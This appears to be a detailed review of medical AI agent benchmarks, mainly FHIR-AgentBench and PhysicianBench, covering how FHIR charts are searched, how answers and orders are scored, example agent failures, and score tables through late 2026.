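The 2,931 questions are less varied than their number might suggest because they come from 80 templates, according to Verily's *Introducing FHIR-AgentBench* (2025). Each template has about 37 versions on average, with different patients, drugs or dates, so an agent that misunderstands one template can get dozens of questions wrong.

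### Why the charts are hard to search

Each patient has about 9,000 resources on average, and a full record contains 3 million tokens, or roughly 330 per resource. Lee and colleagues first tried giving models the whole record, which consistently failed. In the main experiments, they limited every model to 32,000 tokens at a time, enough for about 100 resources, or 1% of an average record.

Even an agent that searches selectively has to know which resource type to search. In one example, the agent had to count the recorded outputs from a patient's ostomy, a surgical opening that drains into a bag. It searched Procedure resources, a natural guess because an ostomy is created by an operation. It fetched 98 of them, found no ostomy output and answered 0. The nurses had recorded the outputs as volumes of fluid, and the chart stored all 68 measurements as Observations.

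Drug names cause more trouble because most medication orders in these charts refer to a separate Medication resource instead of naming the drug. When Lee and colleagues' agent had to count famotidine prescriptions in a patient's last hospital visit, it correctly fetched the patient's visits and all 77 medication orders. It then wrote code that looked for "famotidine" in the field where a FHIR order can name the drug. Every order lacked that field, so the agent answered 0 when the right answer was 1. A Medication resource has no link to a patient, so a search by patient doesn't return it. To find the drug names, the agent has to follow the references in the orders.

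### A respiratory rate under a local code

Another question was when a patient's respiratory rate first fell below 23 "today", with today set to 31 December 2133. The agent searched the patient's Observations for that day under 9279-1, the LOINC code for respiratory rate. The request was well formed, but the server returned nothing, and the agent reported that there was no such observation. The chart had a rate of 21 breaths a minute at 2 a.m., but it was filed under 220210, a code from the hospital's own charting system, with the label "Respiratory Rate".

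The correct answer is empty for about a quarter of the questions, so an agent can't assume that an empty result means it used the wrong code. This agent could have repeated the search without the code and read the labels if its design had allowed more than one search per question.

Searching by label can also give wrong answers. Another agent had to count a patient's haemoglobin tests, searched for the word "hemoglobin" and found three. The correct count was two, because one match was a different item with a similar name. The reliable method is to use the labels to find the local code (51222 here) and then filter by that code.

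Ramesh (2026), in *Why do AI Agents Fail on EHR Data?*, argues that the problem would remain even if hospitals used standard codes throughout. He asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for a patient's total fluid output. The model added up the entries labelled "Void" and got 7,015 ml, but the expected answer was 7,515 ml, because another 500 ml was recorded under "Foley", a type of urinary catheter. Ramesh points out that in SNOMED CT "measure of urine output" isn't filed under "fluid output", so even a search of the whole standard category would miss urine. Somebody has to decide which codes count as fluid output and write them down. Ramesh's company sells training in health data standards, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the example supports it.

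Local codes are a realistic difficulty, and the Stanford charts in MedAgentBench have them too. But a hospital that installed an agent could give it a list of the hospital's codes, much as Jiang and colleagues did in their context notes. A doctor new to the hospital wouldn't know the code 220210 either, and would look for the words "Respiratory Rate" on the screen. FHIR-AgentBench therefore partly measures how well an agent copes without documentation that a hospital could provide.

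### Measuring the search and the answer

Lee and colleagues score the search separately from the answer. Let R be the set of resources listed in the answer key for a question, and R̂ the set that the agent retrieved. Then:

retrieval precision = |R̂ ∩ R| / |R̂|

retrieval recall = |R̂ ∩ R| / |R|

Precision is the share of the retrieved resources that the agent needed. Recall is the share of the needed resources that it retrieved. Answer correctness is 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. If an agent fetches 1,000 Observations, including the one respiratory rate it needs, its recall is 100% and its precision is 0.1%. It can still answer correctly if it picks out the right Observation.

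Questions with empty answers need a special rule, because R has no members and calculating recall would mean dividing by zero. An agent that retrieves nothing gets 100% for both precision and recall. If it retrieves anything, its precision is 0 and the question is excluded from the recall average.

The published precision figures are hard to reconcile with this rule. In the breakdown by resource type, all five agent designs have 100% precision on the empty questions, although most fetch every record of a type and would rarely retrieve nothing. These questions contribute about 24 points of the best design's 35% overall precision, which makes the agents' searches look much better targeted than they were. On questions about Observations, the best design's precision was 2.4%.

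### Five agent designs

The five agents combine three tools. With the query generator, the agent writes a complete FHIR search, as in the respiratory-rate example. The retriever is simpler: the agent names a patient and a resource type and gets every resource of that type, or gives an ID and gets that one resource. The code interpreter runs Python code that the agent writes to process the records it has retrieved. A single-turn agent retrieves once and then answers. A multi-turn agent can look at the results and search again. Lee and colleagues tested all five with o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025:

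| Design | Precision | Recall | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single turn, query generator | 46% | 43% | 25% |
| Single turn, retriever | 41% | 58% | 22% |
| Single turn, retriever and code | 41% | 58% | 33% |
| Multi-turn, retriever | 33% | 71% | 20% |
| Multi-turn, retriever and code | 35% | 68% | 50% |

Multi-turn agents found more of the evidence, since some questions take more than one search. To check whether a patient had a certain ultrasound procedure during their first hospital visit, for example, an agent has to find the visit and then the procedures linked to it. But when agents had to read the evidence without the help of code, the multi-turn agent did slightly worse than the single-turn one. Using code raised the multi-turn agent's score from 20% to 50%.

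The effect of code depends heavily on the type of record that holds the answer:

| Records needed | Multi-turn, no code | Multi-turn, with code |
|---|---|---|
| Condition (diagnoses) | 97% | 100% |
| Procedure | 92% | 81% |
| Encounter (hospital visits) | 89% | 79% |
| Patient (personal details) | 0% | 57% |
| Observation | 0.7% | 37% |
| Medication orders and drugs | 5% | 14% |
| None (empty answer) | 9% | 74% |

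Patients have few hospital visits, and the model answered questions about these visits better by reading the records directly than by using code. When there were thousands of lab results and vital signs, it almost never succeeded without code. Medication questions remained difficult with or without code, mainly because the agents didn't follow the references to the drug names.

About half of the 30-point improvement comes from the empty questions. They make up 24% of the test, and the share answered correctly rose by 64 points, which adds about 15 points to the total. An agent that replied "nothing found" to every question would score about 24%, more than either agent that had a retriever but no code. MedAgentBench has a similar weakness, since an agent can pass many of its tasks by doing nothing. A score on FHIR-AgentBench is therefore much more informative with separate figures for empty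 and non-empty questions.

Searching in several turns doesn't always improve results. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a later test on synthetic patients, compared three models that received the relevant part of the chart directly with the same models working as agents. Every model did worse on every task except diagnosis when it worked through tools, even though the agents had the same information. In diagnosis, where the evidence is scattered over years of records, the agents beat the models that answered in one go. FHIR-AgentBench resembles the diagnosis task in that the charts don't fit in the model's context, so they have to be searched.

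### How much the token limit explains

Lee and colleagues conclude from the effect of code that language models struggle with FHIR's nested structure. That is probably part of the explanation, but the 32,000-token limit is another possible factor. A retriever that returns all of a patient's Observations can easily exceed the limit. An agent with a code interpreter doesn't have to read all those records, because its program can filter them and print only the few relevant lines.

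*FHIRPath-QA* (Frew, Bheda and Tripp, 2026) provides some evidence on this from a similar test on the same 100 patients, in which models read the retrieved records without a 32,000-token limit. On questions phrased the way a clinician would ask them, o4-mini answered 33% correctly, and the records exceeded its full capacity in 36% of cases. GPT-4.1 mini, which can take in more text, answered 42% correctly, and the records were too long for it in only 17% of cases. When the records did fit, the two models did almost equally well, at 51% and 50%. Capacity therefore accounts for the difference between the models, but not for the roughly half of questions they got wrong when the records fit.

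Reading the records this way also uses many tokens, and Frew and colleagues measured an average of about 630,000 per question for o4-mini. They also had the model write a query in FHIRPath, a language for picking values out of FHIR data, and a program then ran the query on the full record. This method used about 1,600 tokens per question, and o4-mini's accuracy was about the same at 35%. A hospital that expects thousands of questions a day would have good reason to prefer the second method, though neither was accurate enough to rely on.

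The limit made the comparison fair because every model had the same amount of room for text. But it also means that the 2025 scores are weak evidence of how models that can take in far more text at once would perform.

### Later scores

With the best design, the four models in the original experiments had similar scores. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 50%, the open-weight models Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B scored 47% and 46%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 44%. Lee and colleagues took this to mean that the agent's design mattered more than the choice of model. Verily went further and argued that scaling up the model alone wouldn't solve the problem.

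Later results don't fully support this. Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*, tested several models on 424 of the questions, giving them a simple retriever and a Python tool. The scores of Qwen3 models without further training rose steadily with size, from 11% at 4 billion parameters to 39% at 32 billion. GLM-5, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, scored 59%. The four 2025 models probably scored alike because they were similarly capable.

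| Date | Model and set-up | Questions | Correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | o4-mini, best design | 2,931 | 50% | Lee and colleagues |
| December 2025 | Verily's own tuned agent | Several validation sets | 80% | Verily |
| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, no FHIR server | 20 | 65% | Ramesh |
| May 2026 | o4-mini | 424 | 46.9% | Knorr and colleagues |
| May 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | 424 | 51.9% | Knorr and colleagues |
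| May 2026 | GLM-5 | 424 | 58.7% | Knorr and colleagues |
| May 2026 | Qwen3-8B, trained on the test's questions | 424 | 76.7% | Knorr and colleagues |
| May 2026 | gpt-oss-120b | Held-out set | 51.5% | *GRASP* |
| May 2026 | gpt-oss-120b with learned written advice | Held-out set | 58.2% | *GRASP* |

These figures are not equally reliable. Verily reported the 80% for its own agent, which it improved automatically by analysing the agent's failures on this test, and it gives few details of the method. Ramesh's 65% is 13 correct answers out of 20, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. His model also searched the raw files with SQL instead of querying a FHIR server. The table includes no frontier models from late 2026, and today's best models would probably score higher.

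The two highest-scoring agents were both adapted to this test. Knorr and colleagues' model has only 8 billion parameters and scored 20% before training, but after training it beat GLM-5 by 18 points. Doing well here apparently depends largely on knowing these particular charts, such as which resource type holds ostomy outputs and where the drug names are. The trained model still followed the links from orders to drugs only some of the time.

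The *GRASP* experiments show that such familiarity can be specific to one interface. An agent's score on FHIR-AgentBench rose by about 7 points when it used written advice drawn from that test. Advice drawn from MedAgentBench, which also uses FHIR, lowered the score from 51.5% to 47.2% because it led the agent to write tool calls in a form that FHIR-AgentBench doesn't accept. A hospital that adapts an agent to one system shouldn't assume that the benefit will remain if the interface changes.

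### How far to trust the scoring

The agents answer in free text, so Lee and colleagues had o4-mini judge whether each answer matched the key. People then checked 500 of its verdicts:

| Judge's verdict | Answers | People agreed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 331 | 323 | 98% |
| Incorrect | 169 | 160 | 95% |
| All | 500 | 483 | 97% |

The judge accepted 8 of the 168 wrong answers in the sample and rejected 9 of the 332 right ones, so it passed 331 answers where people would have passed 332. These mistakes almost cancel out only because two thirds of the sampled answers were correct, a larger share than any of the agents achieved on the whole test. At the same error rates, an agent with 50% of its answers correct would score about 51%, and an agent with 16.5% correct would score about 20%. The judge may therefore overstate the weakest designs' scores by three or four points, though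 this wouldn't change their order.

A judge might also favor answers from its own model, and o4-mini judged answers that it had produced itself. Knorr and colleagues' results with a different judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, are reassuring. Under this judge, o4-mini scored 46.9%, not far below its original 50%. A board-certified physician agreed with 96.2% of the Qwen judge's verdicts on 424 answers.

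Neither check covers mistakes in the answer key. One question was how many times a patient had come to the hospital in the past year. The agent found two visits and answered 2. The answer in the key is 1, because one visit was an outpatient appointment and the original query counted only admissions. Many doctors would accept the agent's answer, or at least ask what the questioner meant. A judge that compares the answer with the key has to mark it wrong, and the people who check the judge's marking will agree.

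Using a good LLM judge seems a small compromise for questions like these, because the answers are mostly dates, numbers, names, and yes or no. A judge that accepts different wording also avoids MedAgentBench's problem with correct answers in the wrong format. The 3% error rate matters more as agents improve, since the judge's mistakes could be as large as the difference between two agents scoring 95% and 97%.

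### What the questions leave out

Lee and colleagues dropped questions about groups of patients, such as how many people in their fifties have a certain disease. A FHIR server returns such data in many pages and may limit how fast a program can request them, so most of the running time would have been spent waiting for the server. FHIR works best for looking up one patient at a time, and most bedside questions are about one patient. But hospital staff also need to know which patients on a ward have an infection or are overdue for a test, and FHIR-AgentBench doesn't test whether an agent can answer such questions. Lee and colleagues hope to add them as servers get faster.

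The records come from one hospital and also leave out free-text clinical notes, according to PhysioNet's *MIMIC-IV Clinical Database Demo*. Doctors often record the reason for a decision only in a note, so the test contains questions about what happened and when, but not why. In a real chart, a missing record may mean that nothing happened or that nobody wrote it down. *PatientFlowSynth* (2026) examines missing evidence under controlled conditions.

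Verily is building parts of its tuned agent into Verily Me, a consumer app whose users are unlikely to phrase questions the way clinicians would. Frew and colleagues tested how much this matters by rewriting their questions in patients' language. The change made almost no difference for the two stronger models that read the retrieved records, but GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 24% to 15%.

The tools in the original test also always work properly. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran 100 of the questions with each of five kinds of fault, including temporary server errors, incomplete histories and results that belonged to another patient. The small open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B answered 133 of the 500 faulty runs correctly. It answered 175 correctly when the prompt explained how to check for such faults, and 187 when a program between the agent and the server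 checked each result automatically. The difference between 175 and 187 was too small to be conclusive.

The biggest omission is that agents can only read records. This makes the test easy to run, because agents can't alter charts and the server never needs resetting. It also means that every wrong answer counts the same. The agent that overlooked the famotidine order lost credit for one question out of 2,931. In a hospital, an agent that believed the patient wasn't taking the drug might have ordered it again.

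## PhysicianBench: long consultations with orders that are carried out

Liu and colleagues at Stanford released PhysicianBench in May 2026. It has 100 tasks in 21 specialties. A typical task takes about 27 tool calls and requires the agent to read the chart, decide on treatment or further tests, place orders and write a note. When the agent orders a drug, the order goes into the patient's chart, and the agent can search for it afterwards. MedAgentBench discards orders, and FHIR-AgentBench has none.

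The tasks come from Stanford's electronic consultations (e-consults), in which a primary care doctor sends a written question to a specialist, who reads the chart and replies without seeing the patient. E-consults suit this kind of test because the specialist, like the agent, had only the record to work from. Liu and colleagues started with 185 cases and kept those that needed at least two separate steps of reasoning and several kinds of chart data, so the tasks are probably harder than the average e-consult. Thirty-four tasks are about investigating a disease or an abnormal result, 27 about planning treatment, 26 about prescribing, and 13 about interpreting results.

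### Fourteen tools and a fresh server

Nine of the agent's 14 tools search the chart. They cover personal details, diagnoses, lab results, vital signs, social history, medication orders, procedures, orders for tests and referrals, and clinical notes. The two earlier tests have no clinical notes. Four tools create medication orders, requests for tests or referrals, appointments, and messages, which nobody answers. The last saves a file, usually the agent's note or plan. No tool changes or cancels an existing order, so the agent can only write in a note or message that a drug should be stopped.

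Each task has its own container with a HAPI FHIR server whose database already holds the patient's record, so the data doesn't have to be imported at the start of every run. After grading, the program deletes the container along with any orders the agent placed. Twelve models made three attempts at each of the 100 tasks, so the experiments needed 3,600 containers. Jiang and colleagues avoided the same number of restarts by never changing the chart, but a restart matters less when the agent makes dozens of tool calls per run.

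The program that runs the agent is about 300 lines long. Liu and colleagues avoided ready-made agent software so that differences in score would come from the models. The program cuts off any search result after 10,000 characters and adds a message suggesting a narrower search. It also stops an agent that gets the same error from the same tool five times in a row.

To protect privacy, Liu and colleagues changed names and values in the Stanford records, removed some diagnoses, drugs and procedures, and added plausible but irrelevant ones. A language model inside Stanford's secure network rewrote the notes in a different style. The resulting charts keep the length and mixture of illnesses of real ones, but the notes are probably tidier than what doctors type. The project's website calls the record in each container "synthetic", while the paper describes real patient records, but they are somewhere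 in between because they are real records that have been substantially altered.

### A patient with adrenal insufficiency

In one published task, a 69-year-old woman takes 15 mg of hydrocortisone a day because her body makes too little cortisol. She messages the clinic about fatigue, poor appetite, unstable blood pressure and a fast heartbeat. The agent has to act as her endocrinologist, decide whether the dose is adequate, and save a management plan.

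The right treatment depends on the cause. In primary adrenal insufficiency, or Addison's disease, the adrenal glands themselves fail. They usually stop making aldosterone as well as cortisol, and patients take fludrocortisone to replace the aldosterone. This patient has the secondary form, in which the glands lack the pituitary signal to make cortisol but still make aldosterone. Fludrocortisone is then unnecessary and can raise blood pressure, lower potassium and overload the body with fluid.

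Liu and colleagues published a full attempt by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. The agent began with broad searches of the patient's diagnoses, drugs, lab results and vital signs, then searched for particular codes. Many of these searches found nothing. In the clinical notes, it found a telephone note from 2 June 2022 recording that she had secondary adrenal insufficiency, diagnosed in 2019 and attributed to steroid eye drops and opioids. The agent wrote that the note was very informative and kept searching. A search for diagnosis code E27.4 returned no entries, although the chart contains E27.40, the code for the same diagnosis with one more digit.

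The agent then wrote a plan for Addison's disease. It based the diagnosis on a high level of renin (a hormone that rises when the body lacks aldosterone), low-normal sodium and high-normal potassium. Her aldosterone would be low in Addison's, but it wasn't, and the agent didn't explain why. The plan raised her hydrocortisone to 20 mg a day, within the usual range of 15 to 25 mg, and added fludrocortisone. It also mentioned a referral to cardiology, but the agent never created one.

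The task has six checkpoints, and the attempt passed two of them after 44 tool calls:

| Checkpoint | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cause, current dose, lab results and vital signs | Hybrid | Fail |
| Recognise the secondary form and a dose at the low end of the range | LLM judge | Fail |
| Propose a specific new dose, with reasons | LLM judge | Pass |
| Create a referral to cardiology | Code | Fail |
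| Say what to do if the symptoms don't improve | LLM judge | Pass |
| Write a complete plan without unsafe advice | LLM judge | Fail |

The agent mentioned a referral in a file but never created one in the chart, so a script that queries the server for a ServiceRequest finds none.

The agent had some excuse for not ordering the referral. The instruction calls for a plan that includes referrals, and the direction to place orders with the creation tools appears only in the general system prompt. The agent's plan also made the referral conditional on the patient's blood pressure staying poorly controlled after four to six weeks. Some doctors might do the same, but the checkpoint requires the referral now.

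### How the 670 checkpoints work

Each task has five to nine checkpoints, and there are three kinds of grader. The code grader queries the server for resources dated after the task started, so it doesn't count older orders as the agent's. It can check a drug's name, dose and frequency. It can accept a range of doses rather than a single value, because competent doctors often choose slightly different doses.

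The hybrid grader checks facts that have one right answer but can be written in many ways. An example is the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat. A script calculates the score from the patient's age, sex and diagnoses. A language model finds the score in the agent's note, and the script compares the two. The language model only has to locate a number, so it is unlikely to make a mistake.

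The LLM judge grades clinical reasoning and documentation. Its rubric for each checkpoint lists the facts the answer must contain, the steps for checking them, and the conditions for a pass, a partial pass or a fail. In the adrenal task, the last rubric lists fludrocortisone as an unsafe recommendation. Rubrics this specific should produce more consistent verdicts than asking a model whether a plan is good.

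An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint. This rule is sensible for medicine, where a correct diagnosis doesn't make up for a dangerous prescription, but it also compounds grading errors. An LLM judge grades four of the adrenal task's checkpoints. If it wrongly failed 3% of good answers, about the rate in Lee and colleagues' much simpler test, a flawless agent would still fail the task about one time in nine (1 − 0.97⁴). Grading errors will matter more as agents improve, but current agents are still far from flawless.

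Scores under this rule also don't show how close an agent came to passing. One mistake can make an agent fail several checkpoints, as in the adrenal task, where the wrong diagnosis made both the assessment and the written plan wrong. In other tasks, an agent may get the same zero only because it didn't mention a follow-up test.

### What valid tasks cost in physicians' time

A language model drafted the instruction, solution and checkpoints for each task from the original e-consult. A physician then used a checklist to review whether the instruction was clear, whether the reasoning was sound and complete, whether any step could harm the patient, and whether the facts matched the chart. An agent turned the physician's comments into proposed edits, which physicians approved or rejected one by one. This cycle continued until they had approved everything.

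A review session took about 20 minutes per task, and tasks needed at least two rounds on average. That comes to at least 67 hours of review for 100 tasks, not counting the specialists' original replies or building the software. Using the language model saved physicians time because they corrected drafts instead of writing tasks from scratch.

Eleven physicians with 5 to 12 years of experience reviewed the tasks. Eight were in internal medicine, and the others were a cardiologist, a psychiatrist and an emergency physician. The tasks also cover dermatology, gynaecology, neurology and other fields in which none of the reviewers specialised. Liu and colleagues argue that a certified specialist had already settled each case in the original e-consult, so the reviewers only had to check that the task matched that reply.

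This division of labour is reasonable, but it makes each answer key depend largely on one specialist's opinion. In *Don't stop the heart*, outside clinicians agreed with the recommended management of difficult potassium cases only two thirds of the time. If specialists disagree that often about these consultations too, some plans will fail the rubric even though another specialist would have approved them.

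### The results of May 2026

| Model | One attempt (pass@1) | All three attempts (pass^3) | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28% | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18% | 25.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18% | 16.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 13% | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | 18.7% | 6% | 35.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 (open) | 17.0% | 5% | 42.4 |
| Grok-4.20 | 5.3% | 1% | 16.7 |

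GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released a month earlier, led by almost 15 points. Liu and colleagues compared its attempts with those of Claude Opus 4.6 and concluded that GPT-5.5 didn't know more medicine. Both models rarely reached outright wrong conclusions, and they did so at similar rates. But GPT-5.5 stuck more closely to the chart and was more likely to cover every item on the rubric. Claude Opus 4.6 once described a patient as not taking a proton pump inhibitor, a type of acid-suppressing drug, when the chart listed one, pantoprazole.

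GPT-5.5 also searched more. But Kimi-K2.6 made as many tool calls and completed only 17% of the tasks, so searching a lot isn't enough.

For both leading models, most reasoning failures were omissions, in which the agent understood the problem but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Some omissions are dangerous and others are trivial, but the score doesn't distinguish them. The score may also favour long answers. Claude Opus 4.6's plan for the adrenal patient was over 14,000 characters long, and a busy doctor might well miss the important sentence, but none of the published checkpoints penalises length.

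The most common failure with orders was the one in the adrenal task, where the agent wrote the right action in the note but placed no matching order. This could do harm in a hospital, because the next doctor to read the note may assume that the referral is on its way. MedAgentBench can also detect a missing order, but its agents don't write notes that could mislead anyone.

### Is clinical reasoning the bottleneck?

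Clinical reasoning accounted for about half of all failed checkpoints, and Liu and colleagues call it the primary bottleneck. But this depends on how many checkpoints test reasoning in the first place. The collaboration behind *InclusionMed* (2026), which audits and reruns medical AI tests, published the number of each type when it ran PhysicianBench on newer models in November:

| Type of checkpoint | Share of all 670 | Share of failures, 12 models, May | Share of failures, GPT-5.5, May | Median failure rate, 10 models, November |
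|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data retrieval | 15% | 12% | 10% | 4.9% |
| Clinical reasoning | 53% | 50% | 43% | 12.8% |
| Action execution | 17% | 19% | 19% | 17.4% |
| Documentation | 15% | 18% | 28% | 14.6% |

Reasoning makes up 53% of the checkpoints and 50% of the failures, so agents failed reasoning checkpoints slightly less often than the average checkpoint. GPT-5.5 did worst on documentation, which accounts for 15% of the checkpoints but 28% of its failures. Some of those failures followed from earlier mistakes, since a note based on a wrong diagnosis also fails. Among the newer models, placing orders had the highest median failure rate. Better reasoning would still prevent more failures than any other single improvement, because so many checkpoints test it. But the figures don't support the idea that agents use the record system well and fail mainly at clinical reasoning.

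In the November results, Claude Fable 5.1 missed only a few checkpoints, on average, in the tasks it failed. The published rates imply that it failed about 62 of the 670 checkpoints (9%). These failures caused it to fail 38 of the 100 tasks, with an average of 1.6 failed checkpoints per failed task.

### Three attempts at the same task

A hospital would want an agent that succeeds every time, but GPT-5.5, whose single-attempt score was 46.3%, completed only 28% of the tasks in all three attempts. That is still much better than the 10% (0.463³ = 0.099) it would have achieved if it had the same 46.3% chance of success on every task and the attempts were independent.

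The published scores contain enough information to work out what happened, but the formulas in the paper need correcting first. For a task with c successes in n attempts, the paper prints:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = cᵏ / nᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With three attempts and k = 3, the first formula gives 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. Its average over 100 tasks would have to be a whole percentage, but the paper reports 57.4% for GPT-5.5. The second formula would give a task with two successes a score of 8/27, so its averages would usually not be whole percentages. All twelve reported pass^3 values are whole numbers, so pass^3 is almost certainly the number of tasks with three successes.

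Tang and Wang (2026), in *MedHarnessBench*, a later study that reran the test, give a different formula for pass@3, which they say follows PhysicianBench:

pass@3 = 1 − (1 − c/3)³

Under this formula, one success counts as 19/27 and two count as 26/27. It fits the published table. GPT-5.5 had 139 successes in 300 attempts, 84 of them on the 28 tasks that it always completed. Let a be the number of tasks it completed once and b the number it completed twice:

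a + 2b = 139 − 84 = 55

(19/27)a + (26/27)b = 57.4 − 28 = 29.4

The only whole numbers that fit, after rounding, are a = 13 and b = 21. The same method gives whole-number solutions for Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The 100 tasks then divide up as follows:

| Successes in three attempts | GPT-5.5 | Expected if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
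| None | 38 | 15 |
| One | 13 | 40 |
| Two | 21 | 35 |
| Three | 28 | 10 |

Success depends heavily on the task. GPT-5.5 either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt at 66 of the 100 tasks, and its results varied on the other 34. Running the agent again would therefore have limited benefit. Three attempts per task would produce at least one success on 62 tasks, but a hospital would need a doctor to identify the successful attempts.

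The pattern also appears outside medicine. In *ShellBench* (2026), a test of everyday computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 62.5% of single attempts and completed 48.8% of the tasks in all three attempts, twice the share expected if every task were equally difficult.

Because the failures are concentrated in certain consultations, a hospital could give the agent only the consultations it handles reliably, if it knew which those were. PhysicianBench is too small to identify them. GPT-5.5 scored 59% in endocrinology and 29% in kidney and urinary medicine, but the second figure comes from only eight tasks.

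### Scores of later models

The InclusionMed collaboration used the original agent program and scoring rules and gave each model one attempt per task. Tang and Wang report only pass@3, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the rest:

| Date | Model and set-up | Measure | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | pass@1 | 46.3% | Liu and colleagues |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | pass@3 | 57.4% | Liu and colleagues |
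| October 2026 | GPT-5.5, original set-up | pass@3 | 38% | Tang and Wang |
| October 2026 | GPT-5.5, with medical support software | pass@3 | 45% | Tang and Wang |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | pass@1 | 62% | *InclusionMed* |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | pass@1 | 61% | *InclusionMed* |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | pass@1 | 59% | *InclusionMed* |
| November 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | pass@1 | 55% | *InclusionMed* |
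| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | pass@1 | 46% | *InclusionMed* |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | pass@1 | 41% | *InclusionMed* |

The best score rose by about 16 points in six months, and lower-scoring models improved faster. DeepSeek's best result rose from 18.7% to 55%, and Kimi's from 17% to 41%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs $1.20 per million output tokens, while Claude Fable 5.1 costs $50 and scored only seven points higher.

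GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score of the 22 models in *InclusionMed* on two tests in which models answer clinical questions without a record system, but on PhysicianBench it did no better than GPT-5.5 had in May. It failed 19.6% of the checkpoints for placing orders, compared with 10.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, and also failed more of the reasoning checkpoints. This is further evidence that a model can answer medical questions well without working well in a patient's record.

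The lower score in Tang and Wang's rerun is harder to explain. A model's pass@3 can't be lower than its pass@1, so GPT-5.5 must have succeeded in at most 38% of single attempts, compared with 46.3% on the same tasks in the original. Tang and Wang also allowed 100 actions per task, but they limited each of the model's turns to 16,000 tokens, which might have cut some of its work short.

The software that Tang and Wang added tracks the workflow, checks that the agent has the evidence it needs, and verifies that orders were saved. It helped seven of the eight models they tested on PhysicianBench. The weakest, Kimi K2.7 Code, rose from 2% to 15%. *MedicalHarness* (2026) compared combinations of models and this kind of software on other medical tasks. It attributes about a quarter of the variation in scores to the software and how well it suits the model. Small differences between scores from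 different set-ups therefore mean little.

### How much can 100 tasks show?

*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), which presents a test based on emergency patients with chest pain, criticises PhysicianBench for having only 100 cases. The usual margin of error shows how much this matters. If the tasks are a random sample of all the consultations one might have chosen, a score p from n tasks has a 95% margin of about:

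±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

| Test | Tasks | Score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysicianBench | 100 | 46% | ±10 points |
| MedAgentBench | 300 | 70% | ±5 points |
| FHIR-AgentBench | 2,931 | 50% | ±2 points |

Averaging three attempts per task reduces PhysicianBench's margin of error only to about 8 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. The paper reports GPT-5.5's score as 46.3 ± 1.2, but the 1.2 covers only the variation between three runs on the same 100 tasks, so it excludes how much the score might change on 100 other consultations.

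These margins overstate how precise the larger tests are, because the tasks within each test resemble one another. FHIR-AgentBench has 80 question templates. If an agent got either every version of a template right or every version wrong, the test would in effect have 80 questions, and the margin would be 11 points. On the same assumption, MedAgentBench would have ten questions and a margin of 28 points. The true margins lie between these figures and those in the table. PhysicianBench has less of this problem because its tasks come from separate consultations in many fields. Its 100 tasks may measure performance about as precisely as FHIR-AgentBench's 2,931 questions.

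Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the margins suggest, because every model faces the same tasks, and a set that happens to be hard is usually hard for all of them. Still, the one-point gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 is a single task in a single run, which is too little evidence for choosing between them.

Tang and Wang's results show how a small sample can exaggerate an improvement. On the subset of 20 PhysicianBench tasks they used to compare their support software with three general-purpose alternatives, their software raised GPT-5.5's score from 31% to 72%. On all 100 tasks, it raised the score from 38% to 45%.

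More tasks would reduce the margin of error, but physicians have to review them. Reducing it to 3 points at a score of 46% would take about 1,060 tasks. With two 20-minute reviews per task, that would need roughly 700 hours of physicians' time, ten times what the present test needed. The same hours might be better used on one specialty or one kind of consultation, so that a hospital would at least get a firm answer about the work it wants to hand over.

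### What the consultations leave out

All the cases come from one institution, so the test can't show whether an agent would cope with another hospital's practices and local codes. The tasks also leave out hospital ward work, such as writing discharge summaries or managing a patient's drugs from day to day. Agents use a data interface instead of the screens doctors work through. *MedUIGym* (2026) cites a screen-based test called PhysicianUIBench, and a later section covers screen-based tests.

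The agent also works alone, whereas a real endocrinologist could phone the adrenal patient and ask whether she had been ill recently or had missed any doses. Liu and colleagues plan to add simulated patients and physicians. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) already combines FHIR tools with cases based on MIMIC-IV, in which simulated patients describe their problems ambiguously and simulated doctors don't state exactly what they want.

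The third gap is in the inputs. Four of the tasks are about interpreting imaging, but the agent has no scans to look at and has to rely on what the chart says about them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HealthAgentBench*, a test from Microsoft Research, tried to widen the inputs. Their agents work in a terminal, typing commands and running programs on files that include X-rays, CT and MRI scans, enormous images of tissue slides, free text and tables of patient data. The first version, from June 2026, had 54 tasks, and the best agent, which used GPT-5.5, completed about 42%. The revised version from October has 75 tasks in nine categories:

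| Agent | Tasks completed | Share | Cost of all 75 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43 | 57.3% | $354 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 38 | 50.7% | $136 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 31 | 41.3% | $120 |

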